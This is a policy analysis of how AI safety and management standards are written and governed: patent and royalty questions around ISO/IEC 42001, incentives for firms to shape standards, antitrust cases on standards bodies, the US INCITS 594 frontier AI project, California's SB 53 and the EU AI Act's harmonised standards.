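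European law has a similar effect, though it works differently. Article 52 of the European Patent Convention excludes schemes, rules and methods for doing business from patentability, but only "as such". The European Patent Office does not apply this exclusion to methods that use a computer, but when it judges whether a method is inventive, it counts only the features that help to solve a technical problem. A computerised approval procedure therefore avoids the exclusion but usually fails the test for inventiveness, because its only new feature is the procedure, which does not solve a technical problem.

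Even without these rules, a patent on a safety practice would be weak. Companies assigned responsibility and assessed risks long before they had AI, so most of the practices are not new. A patent holder would also struggle to prove infringement, since it cannot see how a rival's managers approve a product. Copyright protects ISO's wording, which is how ISO (2023) can charge CHF 225 for a 51-page document, but it does not stop anyone from following the practices described.

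Unlike safety practices, safety techniques can be patented. A watermark for AI-generated text, for example, nudges the model's choice of words according to a secret key, so that a detector with the key can find a statistical pattern that readers do not notice. Companies can patent this kind of technique because it is a specific process that a machine performs on data. The US firm Digimarc built a business on licensing patents for watermarks in images and audio long before anyone needed to label AI output.

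Whether a classifier, a model that screens requests or outputs for dangerous content, can be patented depends on what the claim covers. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox Corp.* (2025), a US appeals court held that using established machine-learning methods on a new kind of data is not patentable by itself. A claim to "using a classifier to detect questions about nerve agents" would probably fail for this reason. A claim to a new design or training method would have a better chance. Later in 2025, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a US patent office panel found that a Google DeepMind invention for training a model on new tasks without losing its skill at earlier ones was patent-eligible. The European Patent Office's guidelines treat classifying images by their low-level features as technical, but classifying text only by its content as linguistic and therefore not technical in itself, a distinction that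 matters for chatbots.

ISO/IEC 42001 avoids patents on safety techniques because it names no techniques. A company must define how it will verify its system and must keep event logs, but it chooses the methods. According to the foreword to the final draft, ISO/IEC had received no notice of any patent needed to follow the standard. If a later standard required one particular watermarking scheme, the owner of a patent on that scheme could be in the same position as the holder of an essential phone patent, and the committee would need the owner to promise licenses on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

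### What a company can gain without a royalty

A company saves money if the standard resembles what it already does. In June 2022, Microsoft published a version of its internal Responsible AI Standard, which made impact assessments mandatory. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment, and Microsoft now presents its certificate as additional assurance over its internal standard. This doesn't prove that Microsoft put the requirement into ISO/IEC 42001, since impact assessments were already common in privacy and environmental law. But a firm that already uses them has less to change than one starting from nothing, whether or not its employees argued for the requirement. In Europe, companies' own policies have also served as first drafts.

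Following a standard can also help a company defend itself against a claim of negligence, and lawmakers sometimes strengthen that defence. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, gave a defence to a company that found and corrected its own violation and otherwise followed a recognised risk-management framework such as ISO/IEC 42001. But a court can find a company negligent even if it follows common industry practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for sailing without radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A company therefore gains most from a standard that is respectable enough to persuade a judge and no more demanding than its current practice.

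Other firms earn money from the standard directly. Certifiers sell audits, consultants sell preparation for audits, and training companies sell courses to both. PECB (2026), a training company, announced in August 2026 that UKAS had accredited its certificates for people who implement or audit AI management systems. A certifier has a reason to prefer a clause requiring a documented annual review over one requiring a single test, because it can bill for the review every year. BSI is in an unusual position because it is Britain's national standards body, which sends experts to ISO and votes there, while another part of the same group sells certification. BSI can keep the two activities separate internally, but its income grows with demand for management-system standards.

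Finally, a company may hope that a voluntary standard will persuade lawmakers not to legislate, or at least to pass milder laws. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the largest international business organisation, calls ISO/IEC 42001 the "cornerstone" of international AI standards. It recommends that lawmakers consider treating conformance with a standard as enough to meet a regulation. It also complains that some participants use the drafting process to promote their own policy or trade interests. The complaint is fair, and it applies to business as much as to governments and campaigners, because a company that expects regulators to accept ISO/IEC 42001 has a strong interest in what the next edition requires.

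### Raising a rival's costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, analyses why a firm may welcome a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself. A dominant firm can gain at once by making its competitors' products more expensive to produce, even if they stay in business, whereas selling below cost to drive them out means taking losses first. Raising competitors' costs works if it raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant firm's own cost per unit.

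In a hypothetical market, one large firm and ten small ones sell a tool that writes up doctors' notes, at $1,000 a year per clinic. The large firm has 10,000 customers and spends $800 a year on each. Each small firm has 500 customers and spends $960 a year on each. A new standard then requires a management system, an audit and the staff to maintain both. This costs the large firm $100,000 a year, or $10 per customer. It costs a small firm $50,000 a year, or $100 per customer, because an audit isn't much cheaper for a smaller company.

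| | Before the standard | Clinics insist on a certificate | Clinics ignore the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per clinic | $1,000 | $1,060 | $1,000 |
| Large firm's profit | $2,000,000 | $2,500,000 | $1,900,000 |
| Profit of each remaining small firm | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Small firms still selling | 10 | 8 | 10 |

If clinics insist on a certificate, small firms must charge $1,060 to cover their costs. In this example, 1,000 clinics give up the tool at that price, two small firms close, and the large firm keeps its customers. The large firm's cost per customer rises by $10 and its price by $60, so its profit rises by a quarter. The remaining 14,000 clinics together pay an extra $840,000 a year. They may still be better off if the audits prevent mistakes that would have cost them more.

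If clinics ignore the certificate, the small firms won't get it, and the large firm will have spent $100,000 for nothing. A voluntary standard raises rivals' costs only when someone, such as a hospital chain, an insurer or a legislature, gives them a reason to adopt it. A firm that wants this effect has to influence purchasing rules and laws as well as the standard.

The best-known historical example comes from American coal mining. Small mine operators complained that large ones had agreed with the miners' union on wages that the small operators could not afford. Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied the dispute in 1968, pointed out that the large mines were more mechanised, so a higher wage for everybody hurt them less. No public evidence shows that any firm supported ISO/IEC 42001 to put smaller competitors at a disadvantage, and the text of the standard provides some evidence against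 this view, because it allows the amount of documentation to vary with the size of the organisation. The International Chamber of Commerce argues that international standards lower barriers for small firms, because one standard can satisfy both customers and regulators. A small supplier that now fills in a different questionnaire for every hospital might well save money with a certificate. CEPA's article predicts that small vendors will struggle to pay for consultants and auditors when they need more than one standard. Which effect is larger depends on the price of an audit and the number of questionnaires it replaces, and a study that collected both would be more useful than further argument about motives.

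### Why so few are paid to write good practices down

A company that invents a better way to report incidents cannot charge others for using it. This is mostly good, because everyone can copy a practice that might prevent harm. But it also means a company that pays an expert to turn the practice into a standard bears the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit.

Suppose drafting a good incident procedure and getting it through a committee takes $150,000 of an expert's time, and 200 companies would each gain $5,000 from having it. The total benefit is $1 million, over six times the cost, yet no company gains enough to pay for it alone. If another company is large enough to gain $200,000, it will pay, and the other 200 will use the result for free. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson described how the largest member of a group often supplies what everyone needs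 while small members benefit without paying.

Large developers will therefore attend for a legitimate reason, and others will benefit for free, but the procedures that large firms write will suit large firms. Certifiers and consultants will also attend because a standard creates their market, as will governments that plan to refer to the text in law. Everyone else needs a subsidy. The EU runs one for digital standards in general. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its StandICT fellowships have distributed more than €7 million to over 900 experts, an average of under €8,000 each. That pays for some travel and a few weeks of work, but not for the years a standard can take.

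Firms that build AI for their own use, and small suppliers with one product, will mostly stay away from standards meetings. Their absence does not mean they are content with the text, because each may have expected to gain less from attending than the trip would cost.

Patent disclosure rules do not reveal any of these motives because they cover only patents. A consultant who sells audit preparation could argue for more documentation at every meeting and have nothing to disclose. The same is true of an employee whose firm wants the text to match its internal policy, or a lobbyist who hopes to avert a law. Requiring participants to disclose who pays them would reveal more, though not what the payer wants from a particular clause.

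### Why the European Commission turned it down

The European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, but it is not a harmonised standard. That status also requires the European Commission's approval, and the Commission had assessed the text and ruled it unsuitable. iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) is the catalogue entry for the Slovenian edition. Soon after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, many advisers expected it to carry legal weight in Europe. In January 2024, the law firm DLA Piper (2024) told its readers that the European bodies were likely to adopt it and that it would therefore become a harmonised standard.

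Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said ISO/IEC 42001 could not cover this requirement because "risk" has a different meaning in each text and the two management systems have different purposes.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", with a note that this effect can be positive or negative. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For example, a hypothetical recruiter's software rejects many qualified applicants over 50, and the company saves money on interviews and receives no complaints. Under the AI Act, this is plainly a risk to people's rights. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company has to identify risks that "aid or prevent" reaching its own AI objectives,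 and the software helps it meet them. The company must also carry out an impact assessment covering individuals and groups and consider the results, so an honest recruiter would find the problem, but would then compare the harm with criteria it had set itself.

The standard does take some account of people outside the company, and critics sometimes make it sound worse than it is. A note even allows a company to use the definition of risk in ISO/IEC Guide 51, the two organisations' guide to safety standards, which is nearly the same as the AI Act's, but the committee left this suitable definition optional. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a briefing from scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes more generally that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of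 individuals.

A company uses ISO/IEC 42001 to manage AI responsibly while pursuing its own goals, whereas a provider uses the Article 17 system to comply with the Act. Article 17 therefore requires a strategy for regulatory compliance, including the official assessment that a product must pass before sale. A comparison by BSI (2026) found nothing on this in ISO/IEC 42001. Article 17 also requires procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, while the incident control in ISO/IEC 42001 concerns reporting to users.

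The Commission's finding does not establish that industry shaped the international standard to suit itself, although it is sometimes taken as a sign of that. The definition of risk is poor evidence because the AI committee inherited "effect of uncertainty" from ISO, which uses it across its management-system standards. The decision to make the safety definition optional is somewhat better evidence, but the committee may have done so because the standard was meant for every kind of organisation in every country, including many that face no product-safety law. Only the committee's working papers could settle the question.

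The Commission asked for a new standard instead. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal cited it. The International Chamber of Commerce had asked for regional standards to be identical to international ones wherever possible. Its concern about duplication has some basis. CEPA's article predicts that companies will adopt both standards, and an extra audit costs a small firm more per customer than a large one. The Commission's choice probably protects individuals better, but it also raises small firms' costs, as a rule written by their largest competitor might have done.

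### The case for standards without royalties

Many people in standards work would see the absence of patents as the best thing about ISO/IEC 42001. No patent holder can wait until organisations depend on the standard and then demand high fees, and the committee had no licensing promises to collect. A clinic in Nairobi can follow every clause and owe nothing beyond the price of the text. India adopted the standard unchanged within eight months of publication, and the US agency NIST could publish a table matching its voluntary risk framework to the standard's clauses without asking anyone for a licence.

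Free use is an advantage. Mueller and Yoo count easy scaling across borders among the main strengths of private standards, and royalties would hinder that. It is less clear that the absence of royalties makes agreement easier. The European committee that writes standards for the AI Act also deals mostly with practices that nobody can patent, and the Joint Research Centre reported that its members had often found it hard to agree even on the scope of new projects. But a company can satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 with criteria of its own choosing, or ignore the standard, while the European standards help determine whether a product may be sold, which gives committee members a reason to fight over the text.

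## The US frontier AI risk standard and the rules against domination

In June 2026 a US standards committee began recruiting people to help write a risk management framework for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Almost any organisation can use ISO/IEC 42001, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. The committee needs those companies' expertise, and they could easily come to control the committee. US standards bodies have participation rules meant to prevent this.

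### INCITS project 594

The project belongs to INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits INCITS and many other bodies, which must follow ANSI's procedures to publish an American National Standard. In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), ANSI announced the project as INCITS 594, a "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". The framework will cover every stage of managing risks to public safety and security, including the creation of advanced cyber or biological threats.

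ANSI did not name whoever proposed the project. The rules of INCITS (2021) allow any person or organisation to submit a proposal, member or not. The two people ANSI quoted in its announcement were Rohit Israni, who chairs INCITS's AI committee and runs a company called CertientAI, and Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum. ANSI also picked Meserole to moderate a session on the subject at its July conference. The Forum clearly supports the project, but that doesn't prove it wrote the proposal.

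A lot will depend on which models count as frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines them, for the purposes of membership, as general-purpose models that outperform all others that have been widely available for at least 12 months. California's frontier AI law counts any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the Forum's definition, a model stops counting once a better one has been widely available for a year, even though it is no less able to help with a cyberattack. California's definition would still cover the older model, but it may never cover an equally capable model trained with less computation.

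INCITS opens its committees to organisations with a direct and material interest in the work. Membership of a technical committee cost $2,275 in 2024, according to INCITS. The fee covers one main representative and any number of alternates (INCITS, *Membership Info*). A company can therefore send ten engineers for the same fee as one, but it still has only one vote. New members must attend meetings before they can vote.

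An April 2024 copy of INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page, which is probably incomplete, listed 42 members of the AI committee. They included Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and Apple, five federal agencies, two universities and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. According to INCITS's *AI* page, the committee's four officers around that time came from CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft.

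The AI committee's work is advisory. INCITS's Executive Board is the "consensus body", the group whose vote decides whether a draft goes to ANSI for approval. In 2024, INCITS charged large producers $46,000 for a board seat, about 20 times the price of a committee seat. Producers with revenue under $25 million paid $11,100. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies, sponsors INCITS and runs its secretariat.

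In 2007 and 2008 INCITS had to decide how the US would vote on making Microsoft's Office Open XML document format an international standard. BetaNews' *US INCITS Votes to Approve OOXML With Comments* (2007) quotes an objector who complained that the technical committee had found "many hundreds of technical flaws" and that approval would be a "political decision". The board voted to approve anyway, with comments. By March 2008 the technical committee had changed its position and recommended approval, as one of its members reported in *US V1 technical committee votes to recommend Approval of DIS 29500* (2008), and the recommendation went to the board for another ballot. A company that fails to persuade the technical committee can therefore try again with the board.

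Under the 2021 rules, a draft needs yes votes from at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no, and from more than half of all voting members. Both thresholds apply in the technical committee and on the board. INCITS revised its approval criteria in the next edition of the rules and in late 2025 asked for comments on further changes, so the current thresholds may differ.

INCITS numbers a project only after approving it, so project 594 had been approved by June, and the committee could accept drafts from anyone. The standard still had to go through a 60-day public review, a 14-day board ballot and ANSI approval. Speakers at the July conference included people from the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic, Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. ANSI reported in *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) that the sessions covered how capability thresholds could be used in place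 of data that does not exist yet, and how abstract a standard must be to last. A more abstract standard lasts longer but gives auditors less to check. The report did not mention a draft.

### The boiler letter

Two Supreme Court cases show what can go wrong when companies with a stake in a standard also control the procedure. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted. One clause required boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low. McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel, a small competitor, sold one with a time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important customer, a Brooklyn gas company.

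A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chair of the society's subcommittee for that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chair, who worked for an insurance company, and planned a letter asking the society whether a cut-off with a time delay met the code. The society's staff passed the letter to the chair, who drafted a reply suggesting that a time delay was unsafe. The society sent the reply under its own name. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to discourage customers from buying from Hydrolevel, which eventually sold its assets for salvage.

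The Court held by six votes to three that the society was liable under antitrust law, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The two men had acted with the society's apparent authority, and the majority thought liability would give the society a reason to supervise its volunteers.

The wording of the boiler code stayed the same, and no committee voted on the reply. Under INCITS's 2021 rules, a single chair could not issue an official interpretation of a standard, because it needs a two-thirds vote in the technical committee and another on the board. Disputes over interpretation are likely with a frontier AI standard, since a phrase such as "outside evaluator" can be read in different ways.

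### The conduit vote

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes and many states and cities adopt as law. The code allowed steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings. A maker of plastic conduit proposed allowing its product too. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the association's 1980 annual meeting.

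Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube, the largest of them, brought 155, including sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The companies spent over $100,000 on fees and travel. Group leaders directed the recruits with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and none of the recruits spoke in the debate. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other voters favoured plastic conduit by 390 to 164.

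The association's council rejected an appeal because the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. A jury later awarded the plastic conduit maker $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. Allied Tube argued that it was as free to lobby a private body whose code governments routinely adopt as it was to lobby a legislature. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the outcome. It also said that literal compliance with the association's rules was not a defence. The Court objected to stacking the vote but left companies free to argue for steel on its merits.

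After these cases, a standards body has to watch what its officers do, and a company has to watch how it wins a vote as well as what it votes for. In 2004 Congress let standards bodies limit antitrust damages to the actual loss if they notify the government and follow fair procedures, but the companies that take part do not get this protection. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces today's rules on balance partly to antitrust law and partly to trade law, public procurement and custom, and notes that balance has no settled definition.

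### What ANSI requires

ANSI's current rules (2025) begin with openness. Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, and there must be no "undue financial barriers". A cost of $46,000 may not be undue for a large software company, but few charities could justify it. ANSI has a fund that reimburses consumer representatives for domestic travel.

The rules on balanced membership are flexible. A standards body sorts its voting members into interest categories and must consider at least producers, users and general interest. ANSI's "historical" criteria limit any one category to a third of the members on a safety standard and half on other standards. A body that exceeds these limits must reach out to the missing groups, but it can continue its work if it fails to find volunteers. ANSI can also approve a different formula.

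INCITS would also have to decide whether project 594 is a safety standard. ANSI's announcement refers to public safety, which supports applying the one-third limit, but members could argue that the text is a management framework like ISO/IEC 42001, so only the one-half limit applies.

ANSI defines dominance as using superior leverage, strength or representation in a way that shuts out fair consideration of other views. A standards body does not have to test for it unless someone with a direct interest complains in writing. Outsiders must request the list of voting members, which gives each member's name, affiliation and interest category. "Affiliation" means the organisation the member represents, which may not be their employer. If a member takes part as an individual, the list must name any sponsor, but ANSI counts an organisation as a sponsor only if it pays specifically for that person's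 standards work. A consultant who pays for her own standards work therefore has no sponsor to report, even if she earns most of her income from an AI developer.

Objectors have real procedural protections. The body must try to resolve each objection, explain its decision in writing and show unresolved objections to the voting members before the final vote. ANSI's review board can also refuse a standard it finds contrary to the public interest. Under INCITS's rules, changing "shall" to "should" is a substantive change, so a committee that weakens a clause this way after the public review must hold another one. Changes to earlier working drafts don't require a public review.

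An objector must appeal to INCITS within 15 days of the decision. The objector chooses one member of a three-person panel, the secretariat chooses another, and the two sides agree on the third. INCITS hears appeals only about procedure, so an objector can win by showing that the committee ignored a comment about a risk threshold, but not by showing that the threshold is too high. The objector can then appeal to ANSI.

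### Thirty seats

Suppose the voting body for a frontier AI standard has 30 members in five interest categories: ten frontier developers, eight companies that build products on the developers' models, five consultants, four officials and academics, and three civil society groups. The developers hold exactly a third of the seats, so the body meets the strictest version of the balance rule.

A loose draft recommends that an outside evaluator test each model before release, and a strict draft requires it. All ten developers prefer the loose draft. So do six of the eight product companies, which expect to pay for the tests through higher prices, and four of the five consultants, who have developers as clients.

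The table below applies two voting rules to this body. ANSI's example of a rule that a standards body might adopt requires more than half the members to return a ballot and at least two-thirds of the yes and no votes to be yes. INCITS's 2021 rule has the same two-thirds test but also requires yes votes from more than half of all members.

| Ballot | Yes | No | Abstain | No ballot | ANSI's example rule | INCITS's 2021 rule |
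|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose draft, everyone votes | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| Loose draft, officials and academics abstain, two consultants switch to no | 18 | 8 | 4 | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| Loose draft, only developers support it, few others vote | 10 | 5 | 1 | 14 | Passes | Fails |
| Strict draft, only developers oppose it | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| Strict draft, only developers oppose it, one official abstains | 19 | 10 | 1 | 0 | Fails | Fails |

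The loose draft passes without anyone breaking a rule or recruiting a voter. The developers need ten allies if everyone votes, and eight if the four officials and academics abstain. Under ANSI's example rule, they could win with no allies if 14 members failed to vote, which is why INCITS's extra requirement matters.

The developers can block a text more easily than they can pass one. With a third of the seats, they are one vote short of a veto, and a single abstention by another member would give them that veto. Casting a veto makes sense only for a company that does not need a standard, but even a company that wants one can threaten a veto to get softer wording.

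INCITS's own categories would allow a more lopsided body, because they split producers into makers of hardware, makers of software and makers of both. Ten of each would fill all 30 seats without any category exceeding a third. ANSI forbids creating categories to avoid the balance rules, and such a body would surely draw a complaint about dominance. Still, the categories were not designed for an industry in which a chip maker, a model developer and a cloud company may all gain from the same loose clause.

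Some voting members may also represent the interests of others. A consultant can vote at INCITS after declaring that no voting member is funding the consultant's participation. As with ANSI's definition of a sponsor, a general consulting contract need not count as such funding. A consortium gets its own vote, which an employee of a company that already votes may cast. If the Frontier Model Forum took a seat, one developer's employee could represent it while a colleague voted for the developer. On the Executive Board, INCITS treats two companies as one only if one controls more than half of the other, so Microsoft and OpenAI could each have a vote despite Microsoft's minority stake in OpenAI.

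None of this would mean the developers had done what Allied Tube did. They could each have reached the same view honestly, and a product company that fears higher prices is voting in its own interest. The balance rule does force the developers to persuade somebody. If they held 20 of the 30 seats, they could pass the loose draft alone. But a limit based on what members make or sell doesn't show which members depend on each other, and that may be more useful to know for frontier AI.

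### A first draft from a public agency

Public agencies can try to change who writes the first draft of a standard. In March 2025 NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency, began a pilot project called "zero drafts". It collects comments from anyone, writes a first draft and passes it to a private standards body as a proposal, which the body's committee can rewrite as it likes. The first two topics were testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. NIST published a detailed outline on testing for comment, and by May 2026 its AI Consortium had a task group on the testing draft, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

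NIST's comment process should help people who lack the money or time for committee work. A university researcher can send NIST a ten-page comment without paying a fee, travelling or attending meetings for two years. NIST also pays for the drafting, which removes one advantage that a large company has when it offers a committee a finished text. Comments are not votes, so 50 similar letters from one industry need not outweigh a single good one.

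Companies can still do a lot to shape the standard at this stage. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) offered NIST the technical expertise of its member firms and the consensus they had already reached in the Forum's own reports. Such help is useful to an agency with a small staff, and few critics can offer as much. NIST also has some reason to stay on good terms with developers, because slides by NIST (2026) list among its aims voluntary agreements to test frontier models before release, which developers can refuse to sign.

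If NIST writes in the first draft that an evaluator "shall" be independent, the companies on the committee can still change "shall" to "should", and NIST would have one vote against them. According to Govly (2026), which reposts federal purchasing notices, NIST planned to buy a year's membership of INCITS with a seat on the Executive Board.

Zero drafts probably shift some influence over a standard's starting text, but much less over its final text. They may be more useful as evidence, because anyone can compare NIST's draft with the published standard and see what the committee removed, though not who asked for the removal.

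Frontier risk management was not one of NIST's first two topics, and ANSI named no starting text for project 594. The safety frameworks that twelve AI companies have published since a 2024 summit in Seoul are an obvious candidate. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), by researchers from Oxford and other institutions, compares such frameworks with international risk management standards and finds that each could strengthen the other. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

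If the committee writes down what the twelve frameworks have in common, every company will already comply when the standard is published, though it would still be useful to a new developer or to a customer who wants to know the minimum. If the committee starts from the practices of aviation and nuclear power, all the developers will have to do more to comply, and they may well object, with some justification, that nobody has decades of accident data for AI.

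### California's reference to standards

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It gives standards a legal role without making any of them compulsory. A company that has trained a frontier model and earns more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

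A developer can satisfy that clause by explaining that it has considered INCITS 594 and uses only parts of it. But SB 53 also requires the developer to comply with its own published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework commits the developer to following INCITS 594, the wording of the standard matters in court. A developer that releases a model without an outside test would break its commitment if the standard says developers "shall" arrange one, but not if it says they "should".

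The law does not define "industry-consensus best practices" or rank them below national standards. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, which outsiders cannot vote on, could arguably qualify. Developers who dislike the direction of project 594 can therefore turn to the Forum instead, which weakens the bargaining position of everyone else on the INCITS committee. But a judge would give more weight to a standard that had passed public review and won ANSI's approval than to an industry report, and cooperation among rival developers outside such procedures raises antitrust questions.

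A standard written for California would matter outside the state. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants federal rules for frontier AI, counts three states with laws requiring frontier safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report whose lead writer is Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, names New York and Illinois as the states that drew on California's SB 53. INCITS can also submit an American standard to a fast-track international vote.

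Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public officials the means to verify their claims. At present, officials mostly have to check those claims against the company's own framework. INCITS 594 could give them an outside standard for comparison. How far it differs from what companies already do will depend partly on who pays for the committee seats, and the report's list of contributors shows how hard it is to keep track of interests in this field. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The report discloses both moves beside the names, but no INCITS or ANSI rule requires committee members to make such disclosures.

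## Who writes the European standards for the AI Act

The European Union gives standards much more legal force than California, where a developer can satisfy the law by explaining how it took a standard into account. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a power grid, but mostly in general terms. For example, a provider must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "acceptable". Lawmakers left the detailed instructions to harmonised standards, which two private organisations write.

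### From a request to a presumption

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, write the standards. Their members are national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, which has five working groups. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the European Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. It issued a revised request based on the final Act in June 2025. The Commission did not ask ETSI, the telecoms standards body. According to *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, the Commission reportedly thought that US and Chinese companies had gained the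 upper hand at ETSI.

The procedure resembles the one at ISO. Anybody can comment on the finished draft through a national body before the national bodies vote. Working Group 2 probably matters most, because it writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the law). Its convenor comes from Small Business Standards, one of four organisations that the EU funds to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. Those four can take part in the drafting but have no vote.

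The Commission then assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Only the citation creates the presumption of conformity, which extends only to the legal requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", in the words of the Commission's revised request. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that the first cited standard, EN 18286, gives a presumption for Article 17 of the Act, which concerns quality management. A company that sells recruitment software and fully follows EN 18286 still has to show by other means that its training data are good enough and that a person can oversee the system.

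Companies may prove compliance without following harmonised standards, and a regulator may still show that a system that follows them breaks the law. In practice, most providers will follow the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that for most high-risk systems the provider also does its own conformity assessment, so nobody outside the company checks the system before it goes on sale. A loosely worded standard would therefore leave much to the company's judgement.

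In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's top court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and held that the Commission must monitor their preparation closely. Seven Commission officials have registered with JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. They attend meetings, explain the law and review drafts, but they cannot vote and do not write the text. After the Official Journal cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

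### Late standards and a later law

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline for the standards, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026, the Official Journal had cited only EN 18286, and the committee was still working on the other standards, according to European Parliament Research's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

The first standard therefore took about 41 months from the Commission's first request to its citation. That is late for a law with fixed dates but faster than average for a European standard. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) puts the average at six years, which the Commission wants to cut to four. The original deadline for the AI standards allowed less than two years. Much of the delay may come from a schedule that no committee of this kind was likely to meet.

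The EU postponed parts of the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. Its recitals list the delayed standards among the reasons why complying had become harder than expected. The rules for AI used in recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and similar areas now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices and toys apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

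The Commission had first proposed tying the start of these rules to the availability of standards or other support. Delays in JTC 21 could then have postponed the obligations for everyone, which would have given any company that disliked them a reason to slow the committee down. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, so a late standard now hurts providers, who must comply without the presumption of conformity. Some incentive to delay remains because lawmakers have already moved the dates once, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension.

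### Two counts of the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the committee's secretariat for one but got no answer. In January 2025 it published its own count, based mainly on LinkedIn searches for variations of "JTC21". The count included everyone who claimed to be involved and people whom others clearly described as involved, plus a few names from other online material, such as speakers' biographies.

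They found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society, and the other 29 were outside these groups.

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the list. Nearly a quarter worked for US companies, a few of which had several people each. The researchers identified four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. Together they make up at least 15 of the 143 people, or about a tenth. The count supports the claim that business has a majority if consultants are counted as business, but it does not show that the largest technology companies dominate the committee.

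The list is also incomplete. The European Commission wrote in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, so the researchers found at most about 70% of them. Consultants may be overrepresented on the list because they can win clients by advertising that they sit on the committee, while civil servants gain little from doing so, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports membership online. Still, several insiders told the group that the list looked accurate, and the Commission acknowledged in the same reply that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

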